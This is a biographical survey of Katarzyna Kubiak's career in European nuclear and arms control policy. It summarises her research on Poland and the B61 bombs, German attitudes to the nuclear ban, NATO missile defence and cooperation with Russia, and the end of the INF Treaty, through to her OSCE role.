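# Katarzyna Kubiak: a career in European nuclear policy and arms control research

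## Education and posts, from Hamburg to the OSCE

Katarzyna Kubiak is a Polish political scientist who works on nuclear weapons and arms control in Europe. At research institutes in Hamburg, Berlin, Oslo and London she wrote about NATO's nuclear policy, missile defence and the end of the INF Treaty (the 1987 US-Soviet ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km). In 2021 she worked on reports from a series of workshops on how AI and other new technologies affect nuclear decisions. She then became an official at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that includes Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

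Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or an agreed exchange of information about them, usually with some way of checking that the other side complies. It usually aims for strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. *Six Principles for Advancing Strategic Stability* (2022) says that stability between NATO and Moscow long depended on each side knowing the other's vital interests and red lines, and on having ways to keep an accident from growing into a war. The statement is by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), whose participants come from the United States, Canada, Russia and 15 European countries. The group thought that new missiles, cyber weapons and the decay of treaties had already upset the old balance.

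### The doctorate on Poland and the B61

Kubiak comes from Łódź in central Poland. According to Aspen Institute Central Europe's biography *Katarzyna Kubiak*, last edited in April 2018, she took an MSc in international economic relations at the University of Łódź and a master's degree in peace and security at the University of Hamburg. She also took her doctorate at Hamburg, where she defended her thesis on 19 May 2016. The published version is dated 31 January 2018, probably because German universities expect a thesis to be published before they confer the title. In *Poland and the B61*, Kubiak (2018) set out to explain why the Polish government wanted American nuclear bombs to stay in Europe.

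The B61 is an air-dropped bomb, and at the time the United States kept some in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. They are part of its extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Ordinary deterrence has two parties, but extended deterrence has three, which Kubiak calls the protector, the protégé and the challenger. The protector has to persuade the challenger that it would lose more than it gained by attacking the protégé. It also has to persuade the protégé that help will really come, and its own voters that the promise is worth keeping. Kubiak cites a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a British defence minister of the 1960s, that five per cent credibility is enough to deter the Russians but reassuring the Europeans takes ninety-five.

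Most scholars had studied this arrangement from the side of the protector or the challenger. Kubiak wanted to study it from the protégé's side, and Poland was a puzzling case. It has no B61s on its soil and no direct authority over them, and under a 1997 understanding between NATO and Russia it could not host any. Yet when Germany pressed after 2009 to have the bombs removed from German territory, Poland opposed any withdrawal without matching steps from Russia, which had far more short-range nuclear weapons.

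She approached the question through three schools of international relations theory. Neorealists look at the balance of power, liberals at the interests of groups inside a state, and constructivists at norms and ideas. Officials may not state their real motives, and the literature mostly reflects the thinking of nuclear powers, so she used all three theories to draw up as wide a list of possible motives as she could and then asked about them. Between September and December 2013 she conducted 25 interviews with diplomats, politicians, researchers and NATO staff. She also obtained a 12-page written reply from the Polish government.

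Her answer was that the bomb's role for Warsaw was purely political, not military. It helped keep the Americans engaged in Europe, which mattered because Polish governments did not fully trust their European allies to come to their aid. It could also be traded for concessions on the larger Russian arsenal.

In her last chapter Kubiak used this finding to argue against the policy. She asked why Moscow should give anything up to have the B61 removed if Polish officials saw no military use for it. If the bomb's purpose was reassurance, she argued, other things might serve it better, such as American soldiers, joint exercises or ballistic missile defence, which uses radars and interceptors to destroy missiles in flight. The thesis calls missile defence "deterrence by denial" because it discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, while a nuclear threat discourages it by the prospect of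 punishment. The United States was then planning an interceptor site at Redzikowo in northern Poland. Kubiak thought the site would bind Washington to Poland more directly than bombs in other countries could, but she was not convinced that it answered Poland's real security problems.

Kubiak addressed the objection that once the bombs leave Europe, politics may make it impossible to bring them back. She called this a valid argument, but replied that NATO cannot avoid withdrawing them if it wants to end its reliance on nuclear weapons. Her reply only works for someone who shares that goal, as she did. She wrote in her introduction that she regards nuclear weapons as inhumane and supports disarmament.

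The interviews are unusually direct evidence of what Polish officials thought, but they all predate Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Kubiak addressed the annexation in her conclusions, where she expected NATO to rely more on nuclear weapons as Russia abandoned cooperative arrangements. She also thought that new rapid-reaction forces in eastern Europe might eventually take over the B61's reassuring role. That forecast is her own, and the interviews do little to support or contradict it.

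### Berlin, Oslo and London

The early posts are harder to date. The European Leadership Network's biography *Katarzyna Kubiak* gives no dates but appears to list them from latest to earliest. If so, the earliest listed was a fellowship in the Bundestag, the German parliament, followed by field research for the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), an American university consortium that supplies research to US security agencies. The abbreviation is easy to misread in a nuclear policy career, and Aspen Institute Central Europe mistakenly printed it as "New START", the name of the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

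She then joined Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) as a research assistant and wrote the thesis there. The institute does academic peace research and advises German politicians and officials. Kubiak described it as a strong, longtime advocate of nuclear disarmament.

The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin conducts independent research, and its main task is to advise the Bundestag and the federal government on foreign and security policy. Kubiak was an associate there and wrote a study of missile defence and possible cooperation with Russia, published in July 2017.

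She next went to Oslo as a TAPIR fellow at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. The institute is part of Norway's defence university college and researches security policy for the armed forces, the defence ministry and the public. TAPIR is a transatlantic fellowship for people who have recently finished a doctorate in international relations or security.

Kubiak was still in Oslo in April 2018. By 25 October, the date of the European Leadership Network's *European NATO allies muted on nuclear treaty's demise* (2018), she was speaking to the broadcaster Deutsche Welle about the INF crisis as a policy fellow of the network (ELN). The ELN is a London think tank that tries to reach European governments through its members, who are former and serving ministers, officers and diplomats. It had already published Kubiak and Meier's *Updating NATO's nuclear posture* (2015), on whether a change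 to the alliance's nuclear arrangements was necessary, feasible or desirable.

She was still a policy fellow in June 2019, when she published the policy brief *Missile control* (Kubiak, 2019). The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Green party, later introduced her as a senior policy fellow on nuclear and arms control policy, so she was promoted after that summer.

Alongside these jobs she took on advisory roles, including one with the Missile Dialogue Initiative, according to the Women's Media Center, an American organisation that puts journalists in touch with women experts. The VCDNP (2019), a research centre in Vienna, described the initiative as a three-year project of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, supported by the German foreign ministry. It brings analysts and policymakers together to discuss trends in missile technology, and first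 met on 18 October 2019, weeks after the INF Treaty ended.

She is also a former member of the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, Russian and American specialists looking for ways to reduce nuclear arsenals. Its members have included a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences and a correspondent for the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant*. She belongs to the Younger Generation Leaders Network on Euro-Atlantic Security, which connects younger professionals from Russia, the rest of Europe and North America. Like both groups, the OSCE regularly involves Russians in discussions about security.

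### Structured Dialogue Officer

Kubiak's title at the OSCE is Structured Dialogue Officer. Her biographies do not say when she started. The latest European Leadership Network (ELN) report in the Women's Media Center's list of her publications is dated 7 December 2021, which suggests she moved around then or later, though the report could have come out after she left ELN. ELN lists the OSCE post as her current one, but its entry is undated and think tanks are often slow to update such pages, so she may no longer hold it in December 2026.

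Foreign ministers launched the Structured Dialogue in Hamburg in December 2016. Arms control agreements were eroding, and states worried about snap exercises and military aircraft and ships passing too close to one another. According to the OSCE, the dialogue is an informal working group in which senior officials from capitals and the ambassadors of the 57 states discuss military risks and look for ways to narrow their differences. Its chair reports to the chairs of two regular OSCE bodies, the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation. Germany was the first chair, in 2017, and Norway chaired the dialogue in 2025.

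Outside researchers contributed to the dialogue early on. According to the European Leadership Network (ELN), its research director, Łukasz Kulesa, presented a paper to a session in Vienna in June 2017 on military incidents and how to keep them from escalating. Kubiak had drawn on Kulesa's work in her thesis. The ELN was thus connected to the dialogue before she joined either the ELN or the OSCE.

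One stated aim of the dialogue is to revive conventional arms control, which deals with tanks, artillery, aircraft and troops, along with confidence- and security-building measures. Under these measures, governments tell one another how many troops they have and where, announce large exercises in advance, and let foreign officers come and look, but they don't have to limit their forces. A neighbour who knows about an exercise beforehand is less likely to mistake it for the start of an invasion. The OSCE's main collection of these measures is the Vienna Document of 2011. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposed using it as a model for military AI, where he also saw a danger of misperception and unintended escalation.

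The job differs from her earlier ones in subject, since most of her research had been about nuclear weapons and missiles, and even more in whom she speaks for. As a think tank researcher she argued under her own name, and the 2019 brief carried the usual notice that the opinions were the author's own and not necessarily the ELN's. An OSCE official works for all the participating states, which decide by consensus. Her biography describes her work as supporting the dialogue, creating a "conducive environment" and incubating ideas for other OSCE bodies. She may still think that American bombs should leave Europe, but a Structured Dialogue Officer who campaigned for it would lose the trust of many delegations. The working group's output is therefore not evidence of what she believes.

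The OSCE, where Kubiak works, is in poor condition. Douglas (2025), in *Die OSZE als Gradmesser multilateraler Sicherheit*, a study from her former institute in Berlin, called the European security order dysfunctional. On 27 November 2026, however, the OSCE states agreed on a budget for 2027, the second in a row after five years of deadlock, according to h.ua's *Рада міністрів ОБСЄ у Лугано* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Neither the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, nor the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, attended the ministerial meeting in Lugano a week later, according to the same report.

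That meeting ended on 4 December without agreement on a country to succeed Switzerland as chair in 2027. *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces part of a Swissinfo report in which the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel warned that without a chair there would be "no more decisions and no more dialogue". Talks were to continue in Vienna the following week. A vacancy would directly affect Kubiak's field, because the chair country appoints the head of the Structured Dialogue's working group.

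Russia has meanwhile cast doubt on whether the OSCE should have any part in future arms control. Yulia Zhdanova, who leads the Russian delegation to the Vienna talks on military security, was responding to suggestions that the organisation might verify compliance with a new agreement. Her comments to the state news agency appear in Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026). Moscow may be bargaining, since no such agreement is being negotiated. But the OSCE works by consensus, so it cannot take on verification while Russia refuses. For now, the Structured Dialogue can offer at most a place to keep discussing it.

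## Missile defence and German nuclear policy, 2015 to 2017

Kubiak's main publications before she joined the ELN were about Germany. German governments wanted to be loyal NATO members, but also wanted nuclear disarmament and a working relationship with Russia. She examined what they could do when these aims conflicted, first over nuclear weapons and then over missile defence.

### Germany and the nuclear ban

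Kubiak (2015), in *Hold-out or Silent Supporter?*, asked what disadvantages Germany would face if it joined the humanitarian initiative. She wrote the paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation while she was a doctoral student. The initiative was a campaign by governments, the Red Cross and civil society groups that stressed the harm nuclear weapons do to people. According to SWP (2016), its supporters doubted that small steps would ever bring disarmament and wanted to strip the weapons of their legitimacy. They met at conferences in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit and Vienna in 2014. In Vienna, Austria introduced a pledge to "fill the legal gap" for prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons, which campaigners read as a call for a treaty.

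Germany attended all three conferences but refused the pledge. Two foreign ministry officials told Kubiak anonymously that they objected to the statement that nuclear weapons must never be used again "under any circumstances". NATO's deterrence depends on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons in some circumstances.

Kubiak considered three steps: signing the pledge, helping to negotiate a ban, and signing the finished treaty. The pledge would have no legal or military effect. But officials feared that it would reopen the argument within NATO about nuclear weapons, and that so soon after Russia's annexation of Crimea, the allies might give the American B61 bombs a larger role. Chancellor Angela Merkel was also mediating between Russia and Ukraine, and needed her allies' support.

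One official told Kubiak that negotiating a ban would amount to leaving NATO. She disagreed, because the alliance's founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and Spain and Greece remained members after the United States removed its bombs from their territory. She thought it made no sense for Germany to join the talks unless it was willing to sign, because it would anger its allies by joining and then disappoint everyone else by not signing.

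If Germany signed, the B61s would probably have to leave Büchel air base in western Germany, and the base might close, which would threaten about 2,000 jobs. But Germany would no longer need a new aircraft to take over the nuclear role of its ageing Tornados. Kubiak expected little trouble at home. In a 2008 poll, 84 per cent of Germans wanted the weapons gone, though few people pressed the government about it.

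She concluded that none of the three steps would have unacceptable consequences, but that Germany was unlikely to take any of them soon. She did not recommend any of them. Her forecast was sounder than her assessment of the consequences, because nobody could measure the most serious one, the allies' reaction, in advance. She expected heavy American pressure and a loss of credibility, and whether these were acceptable depended on how much one valued a ban.

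In 2017, 122 states without nuclear weapons negotiated the ban treaty, according to IFSH's *Between rejection and accession*. Germany stayed out, but the coalition that took office in 2021 decided to observe the treaty's conference, a middle option that Kubiak had not considered. The campaign group ICAN welcomed this as a first for a country with nuclear weapons on its soil. The United States, France and NATO criticised the coalition over this decision before it had taken office, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *An important TPNW signal from Germany but nothing more*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reported that Germany still hosted 15 American bombs and supported NATO's nuclear deterrence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

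Also in 2015, Kubiak co-wrote a book chapter comparing German and Polish nuclear policies after the Cold War. In the two countries' dispute over the B61 bombs, Germany eventually gave way and agreed that the weapons would stay until the United States and Russia negotiated their removal.

### The missile shield and the Iran deal

At SWP she turned to missile defence. In 2010 NATO had decided to extend its defence against ballistic missiles from troops in the field to the populations and territory of its European members. The United States supplied most of the system. A radar in Turkey tracks incoming missiles, and a command centre at Ramstein in Germany can order the launch of interceptors from American ships or from a base at Deveselu in Romania. The interceptors destroy a missile by colliding with it above the atmosphere. NATO planned to complete the system in 2018 with the Polish base at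 Redzikowo, which did not open until 2024.

In *Germany and NATO missile defence*, Dickow, Kubiak and colleagues (2016) asked which countries NATO's system was meant to defend against. NATO named none, but five states outside the alliance had missiles that could reach its territory: Iran, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Israel and Saudi Arabia were partners, and NATO insisted that the system was not directed against Russia. Syria had fired many of its missiles in its civil war, so Iran was the main justification for the system.

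In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. If the deal held, Iran would have no nuclear warheads to put on its missiles. It could still develop conventional warheads, but these were a much smaller danger to Europe. Dickow and colleagues noted that NATO now justified the shield mostly by the general spread of missiles, and no longer by any particular threat.

They thought it was too late to abandon the project, but advised the Bundestag to hold a thorough debate before approving further German contributions, such as new radars for three frigates. It should ask what the shield was for, whether it would work, and how much say Europeans would have in using it. The American missile defence agency counted 33 successes in 40 interception tests since 2002, but it had published almost nothing about the conditions, and an attacker could use decoys. The costs were also unclear. NATO's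 secretary general had put the price of extending the alliance's command system at under €200 million, while the American ambassador to NATO later spoke of more than €1 billion.

Dickow and colleagues made their argument about Iran conditional on successful implementation of the nuclear deal, and in 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it. The questions about performance and control did not depend on Iran and apply equally to a shield against Russia.

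### Could Russia take part?

Germany had agreed to NATO's missile shield largely because the alliance promised to seek Russian cooperation. By 2017, NATO and Russia had not held talks on cooperation for three years, while construction of the shield continued. In her German-language study *Raketenabwehr* ("Missile Defence"), Kubiak (2017) asked whether it made sense to try again to cooperate and what would have to change.

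Russia's objection rests on the logic of nuclear deterrence. Each side refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate with whatever weapons survived, which is known as second-strike capability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 protected this capability by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. The United States gave notice in 2001 that it would leave the treaty. Russia reacted mildly at first, partly because it doubted the American technology would work. It turned hostile in 2007, when plans for bases in Poland and the Czech Republic became public.

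Russian officials doubted that Iran was a serious threat, but Kubiak thought they worried mainly about how the missile defence system might develop. A few interceptors in Europe could not stop a Russian nuclear strike, but a larger and faster generation might weaken it. Russia would then lose the one capability that made it the equal of the United States.

Russia also disliked having American forces so close. A former director of the American missile defence agency told Kubiak that in 2008 Russia's ambassador to NATO had suggested moving the planned radar and interceptors to Britain, where they would have been better placed to hit Russian missiles on their way to the United States. Kubiak took this as a sign that Russia objected to the eastern European location in itself.

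She listed six possible forms of cooperation. The two sides could:

- tell each other about their plans for missile defence
- share early-warning and tracking data
- coordinate separate systems
- operate systems jointly
- fully integrate their equipment
- develop new components or whole systems together

The more ambitious forms require more trust, and the partners also have to agree on whom they are defending against.

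The talks went furthest on tactical missile defence, which protects troops in the field from shorter-range missiles. NATO and Russia agreed on a shared glossary and held five exercises between 2004 and 2012. After the last one they drafted a joint report but never signed it. Participants disagree about why. Roberto Zadra, the NATO official who led the working group, said Russia had tried to use the results as proof that a single joint system was best, a conclusion the allies thought premature. A German expert blamed the Americans, saying they feared that signing would commit them to cooperating on the larger shield.

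The two sides meant different things by cooperation on that larger shield, called territorial missile defence. The United States wanted to reassure Russia and would have welcomed its radar data, but it didn't need Russian help and never wanted a joint system. In 2007 Vladimir Putin offered the use of a radar in Azerbaijan and argued that this would make the American sites in Europe unnecessary. In 2010 Russia proposed dividing Europe into sectors, which would have made it responsible for shooting down missiles over parts of NATO territory, including Poland and the Baltic states. NATO was not prepared to let Russia defend those areas.

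The two sides came closest to cooperating in 2011, when American and Russian negotiators agreed on two joint centres, one to pool warning data and the other to coordinate plans. Each country would keep control of its own interceptors. Presidents Obama and Medvedev were to announce the agreement at a summit in Deauville, France, but political leaders in Washington rejected it. Kubiak thought they probably did so because Moscow had begun to demand legally binding guarantees and limits on the number, speed and location of the interceptors. The Americans refused the limits, and Congress would not have accepted them anyway. Russia suspended its talks with NATO in October 2013, and NATO broke off working contacts after Russia annexed Crimea.

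Kubiak concluded that most of the proposals would have been technically workable and that the obstacles were political. She recommended separating tactical from territorial missile defence, so that a dispute over one could not block the other. She also recommended that experts from both sides work out a feasible scheme before politicians committed to positions. Meanwhile, she argued, Germany could press NATO to keep the German frigates away from places where their radars could observe Russian long-range missile launches, and it should insist that the shield was not aimed at Russia.

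Her own evidence gives reasons to doubt that missile defence cooperation with Russia would have worked. She questioned whether Russia had ever wanted a joint system, since it did not fear Iran, had little to contribute, and seemed to use its proposals to divide NATO. Congress had also prohibited sharing sensitive missile defence data with Russia until 2027. She argued for trying again because Russia would otherwise respond to the shield with new weapons, making Europe less safe. That is a good reason to want cooperation, but it doesn't make it more likely. Her account of Russian motives relies heavily on public statements and interviews with American and NATO officials.

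Kubiak therefore also planned for failure. She argued that Germany should stay in the project, because leaving would reduce its influence without stopping the shield, but should focus mainly on conventional arms control and nuclear disarmament. Dickow and colleagues had asked for a debate before any expansion, but Germany decided in December 2016 to buy the frigate radars, and Kubiak could see no clear criteria behind the decision. She proposed that Germany buy new missile defences only against a demonstrable threat that the existing system could not handle, or if it had reason to doubt American protection against that threat. The equipment also had to be effective and must not weaken other capabilities.

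Kubiak argued that the government should tell the public plainly that complete protection against ballistic missiles is impossible. She suggested a hotline to reduce the risk that Russia would mistake an interceptor launch for an attack, though she admitted there might be too little time to use it. She also suggested that Germany and France help Russia develop early-warning satellites. She expected fierce criticism from allies but thought Europe would be safer if Moscow could recognise a false alarm.

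### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended any realistic prospect of a joint system. In 2017 Kubiak had worried that NATO might direct its missile defence against Russia over German objections. Instead, Germany took the lead in building defences against Russian missiles. In autumn 2022 it launched the European Sky Shield Initiative, through which European countries buy air defence systems together. Wachs counted 16 other members by June 2023 in *Russlands Raketen und die European Sky Shield Initiative* (2023), and the total has since passed 20.

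Wachs, also at SWP, agreed with Kubiak that a complete shield was impossible, but she thought even partial defences were useful against Russia. They would force it to plan a larger and riskier attack, and make it harder for Moscow to intimidate NATO members by threatening a few strikes. She also expected Russia to expand its arsenal whether or not Germany bought more interceptors. If she is right about that, Kubiak's central argument, that defences without cooperation provoke a build-up, is much weaker than it looked in 2017.

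Kubiak's criteria fit the new situation better than her hopes for cooperation. The hardest case for these criteria is Arrow, an Israeli-American system that Germany wanted for intercepting medium-range ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. In June 2023 Wachs doubted that Russia had any missiles suited to interception by Arrow. Ukraine had already shot down the closest candidate, the Kinzhal, with the cheaper Patriot system, and Russia appeared to have abandoned another, the RS-26. Arrow was also not among the capabilities that NATO had asked its members to acquire. On that evidence, the purchase did not meet Kubiak's criterion of a demonstrable threat.

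Germany signed the contract later that year. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon said its design was based on the RS-26. The launch demonstrated the threat, but Germany had already bought the system. The first Arrow site entered service in December 2025.

The purchase of Arrow may also meet Kubiak's other condition, doubt about American protection, though German officials would have been unlikely to say so. Wachs reported French concern that buying Arrow would signal to Moscow that Germany did not trust NATO's deterrence. Germany's plan to run Arrow nationally at first was close to Kubiak's advice that any defences aimed at Russia should remain under national command and outside NATO's shield.

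Her preference for arms control has fared worse. After the invasion, a foreign ministry official told the broadcaster DW that Germany remained "clearly committed" to arms control. But Futter, Castelli and colleagues write in *Germany* that the German armed forces are now involved in NATO plans for medium-range missiles able to hit Russia.

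## The end of the INF Treaty, 2018 to 2019

Until August 2019, the INF Treaty banned the United States and Russia from having land-based missiles of this kind. The treaty was already in serious trouble when Kubiak began publishing on it in May 2018. Over the next year, she argued that Washington should test Russia with an offer of inspections before abandoning the treaty.

### The treaty and the dispute

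In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach western Europe but not the United States. European governments worried that an American president would not risk American cities to avenge theirs. NATO responded in 1979 by offering talks while preparing to station American missiles in five European countries. The American missiles began to arrive in 1983, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

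The ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km applied worldwide and covered launchers and both nuclear and conventional missiles. It included ballistic missiles, which fall to their target after a rocket boost, and cruise missiles, which fly under power, but not missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Each side could inspect the other's missile sites, but only until 2001. The UK House of Commons Defence Committee's report *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019) called this time limit a flaw because it gave a violator an opportunity to cheat once inspections ended.

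In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2017 of deploying it. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. Russia, which had denied that any such missile existed, then admitted that the 9M729 was real but insisted that its range was below 500 km.

Russia in turn accused the United States of using forbidden missiles as targets in missile defence tests, and said that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Its most serious complaint was about the Mk-41 launcher at the American missile defence site in Romania. American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from launchers of the same type, so Russia argued that the site could fire them too. The United States replied that the Romanian launchers had different electronics and software and could fire only interceptors.

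### A diplomatic way out

While still in Oslo, Kubiak wrote a report for the ELN, *The INF Treaty* (Kubiak, 2018), on how to rescue the treaty or manage its end. She noted that there was then no public evidence that the Russian missile violated the treaty. But she took the American charge seriously and asked why Russia might have built the missile, since the right response depended on the motive.

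Russia denied the breach, so it gave no reason for it. But its leaders had complained for years that nearly all their neighbours could own missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. China had ground-launched ballistic missiles with ranges of roughly 1,000, 2,150 and 4,000 km. India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and North Korea also had missiles that could reach parts of Russia. Moscow had tried to persuade Washington to leave the treaty together, and the two had once proposed opening it to all countries. Neither idea succeeded. Vladimir Putin also resented the American lead in cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not limit.

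Kubiak inferred that the 9M729 was mainly a response to these changes on Russia's European and Asian flanks rather than to NATO's activities. She thought it "rather preciously NATO-centric" to suppose that Putin had invested in a missile simply to break a treaty or divide the alliance. She did suspect, however, that Russia intended its denials to unsettle Europe.

If she was right, NATO had little to bargain with, because nothing it did would remove the missiles of Russia's Asian neighbours. She went through the main military options and found problems with each:

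- **A new American ground-launched missile.** The treaty allowed research but not construction, so the United States would have to withdraw before it could build one. The allies would then quarrel over where to put it.
- **A nuclear cruise missile for the navy.** The United States had kept one until 2011, and it had not stopped Russia from developing the 9M729.
- **More bombers in Europe, or B61 bombs at higher readiness.** American bombers had come in 2014 and 2017 without changing Russian behaviour in Ukraine.
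- **Turning NATO's missile shield against Russia.** This would break a public promise, and the shield could not stop cruise missiles anyway.

She was less dismissive of strengthening NATO's conventional forces in general. The alliance could present this as a response to a pattern of Russian behaviour and offer to reverse it if Russia complied. But she thought military and economic pressure could only support diplomacy.

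Her main proposal was that the United States should go first, by letting Russia examine the Mk-41 launchers and offering to rewrite the treaty's language on drones and target missiles. Russia would then be under pressure to exhibit the 9M729. If it did and the missile proved legal, the dispute would largely be over. If it refused, the United States could much more easily persuade Europeans that Russia was at fault. Kubiak also wanted Trump to promise privately that he would not delay the extension of New START if Russia settled American concerns by, say, the end of 2018.

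The United States would have lost little by offering inspections if its launchers were as harmless as it said. Kubiak's further suggestion, that European allies persuade Washington to accept verifiable limits on NATO's missile defences, was much less promising. She had described in her 2017 study how the Americans refused such limits. The suggestion also fits poorly with her account of the motive, since fewer interceptors in Europe would not address missiles in Asia.

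If the treaty could not survive, she thought Washington should acknowledge Russia's right to leave, as the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because an open Russian withdrawal would do less harm than continued denial. But it should not agree to a joint withdrawal, which would put it on the same footing as the country it accused. NATO should explore defences against cruise missiles, which she preferred to new offensive weapons. The allies should also propose a wider treaty that included countries such as China and India. She thought a ban covering missiles at sea and in the air might be easier to negotiate than one covering only those on land.

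### What withdrawal would cost Europe

On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Kubiak (2018) examined the European reaction in a second piece, *The INF Treaty*, which she wrote for the American journal *Arms Control Today* after moving to the ELN.

Most European governments had said little during the dispute, although the treaty protected them more than it protected the United States. None of the European NATO allies was a party to it, so they did not feel entitled to press either side in public. They were also already within range of other Russian missiles. Some had doubted the American evidence, and Washington needed more than three years to convince them. Kubiak thought their disagreement about how to deal with Russia was probably the most important reason.

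Trump's announcement brought this disagreement into the open. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called the decision a mistake, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, phoned Trump to stress the treaty's importance. But Britain's defence secretary said he was "absolutely resolute" with the United States, and Poland's foreign minister expressed understanding. Trump had also ignored the alliance. In July the heads of all NATO governments had committed to preserving the treaty, and three weeks before the announcement the American defence secretary had promised to decide together with the allies.

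Kubiak accepted that the threat to withdraw might bring Russia back into compliance, but she thought it was risky and that most of the harm would fall on Europe. Without the treaty, NATO would lose its legal basis for demanding that Russia comply. Russia could deploy as many of the missiles it had banned as it liked, and NATO would have no credible military answer in the short term. An American search for bases could divide the allies, and New START might be harder to extend. NATO governments had opposed the nuclear ban treaty by arguing that disarmament should proceed step by step, and that argument would be harder to defend if they let an earlier step be reversed.

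She again recommended mutual inspections but conceded that NATO would struggle to agree on them. Most allies felt that it was Russia's turn to act, and they did not want to appear to be returning to "business as usual". If the treaty collapsed anyway, its successor might cap the number of intermediate-range missiles, keep cruise missiles out of certain areas, forbid nuclear warheads on them, or cover more countries and more types of missile. Until a successor was agreed, each side could promise not to deploy such missiles in Europe if the other did not. She rejected the objection that this would reward Russia, and described a new agreement as an investment in preventing an arms race.

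### The case against her

On 30 November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said Russia had hidden the violation by testing the 9M729 first from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 km. The treaty allowed longer tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each kind of test could look legal by itself. Together, according to Coats, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly well over 500 km and be fired from a vehicle.

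Kubiak included this account in her December article and saw that it complicated her proposal. If the Americans were right and Russia exhibited the missile honestly, Russia would have to destroy every one, so it had a strong reason to refuse or cheat. In January 2019 Russia publicly displayed what it said was the 9M729, but NATO dismissed the display. According to a news report cited by the House of Commons Defence Committee, American intelligence believed the real missile was not there.

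Kubiak wanted an inspection based on the detailed procedures of New START and the old INF inspections, not a display like this one. The display suggests that Russia was more interested in appearing open than in letting experts settle the question. Kubiak argued that even a Russian refusal would be useful. A refusal was less useful after 4 December, when NATO's foreign ministers unanimously declared Russia in breach, though it could still have influenced European voters.

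Kubiak submitted written evidence to the same committee, and the European Leadership Network announced it on 13 March 2019. She wrote that the American agreement with Romania restricted the missile defence site to self-defence and required the United States to notify Romania of any changes to the interceptors or launchers. She therefore did not endorse Russia's charge when she proposed an inspection. She also questioned whether China was a new problem for the treaty. China had owned missiles of the type banned by the treaty since 1970, and in 1987 the ban would have covered 75 per cent of its nuclear weapons. The difference was that the United States now openly regarded China as a strategic competitor.

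The committee considered the Russian counter-charges spurious and worried that mutual inspections might lend them credibility. It also noted that Romania might not consent. Even so, it concluded that the two governments should explore the idea. Meier suggested the same in *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty*. The committee more firmly rejected changes to the treaty, such as limiting the ban to Europe, because they would let Russia gain from breaking it. Hellendorff (2019) went further in *Europe in a Multipolar Missile World*, arguing that the EU and NATO should not try to salvage the treaty at all.

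Frank Miller, a retired American official who had worked on policy for the original treaty, gave the committee evidence that challenged Kubiak's central inference. The known 9M729 deployments were in western Russia, facing Europe, where they would not cover China. He thought Russian planners wanted new missiles for European targets so that they could aim their long-range ones at the United States and China. Ben Fender of the British Foreign Office suspected that Russia had raised China mainly as an excuse to get out of the treaty.

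Other witnesses held views closer to Kubiak's. Jeremy Stocker, a British defence analyst, called China a principal concern for Russia. Putin had complained about other countries' missiles in a 2007 speech, before the Americans made any public accusation, although the six countries he named did not include China. Russia can also move mobile missiles east if needed. But the deployments are better evidence of the missile's purpose than the speeches are, and they suggest that Kubiak underestimated Europe's part in Russia's reasoning.

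Miller also disagreed with her about military pressure, telling the committee that there would have been no INF Treaty without the American deployments of the 1980s. Kubiak had argued that the two situations were not neatly parallel, because this time the Russian missile was not primarily about NATO. Her argument against military pressure therefore depends on whether she inferred Russia's motive correctly, though her practical objections, such as the difficulty of finding a country to host new missiles, do not.

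### Germany looks for a role

Kubiak and Julia Berghofer wrote the chapter on Germany in *Responses to the INF Treaty Crisis* (Sinovets, 2019), a collection on six European countries. They conducted six background interviews and studied parliamentary debates and official statements. The chapter mostly describes what German politicians thought and contains very few recommendations.

The German government agreed that Russia had violated the treaty and accepted the American explanation of the Mk-41 launchers, but it still worked hard for a diplomatic solution. After pressure from Angela Merkel, Trump gave Russia another 60 days before beginning the formal withdrawal. Some sources told Berghofer and Kubiak that Germany had also asked Washington about offering Russian inspectors access to the missile defence sites, without success. This was essentially what Kubiak had recommended in May 2018.

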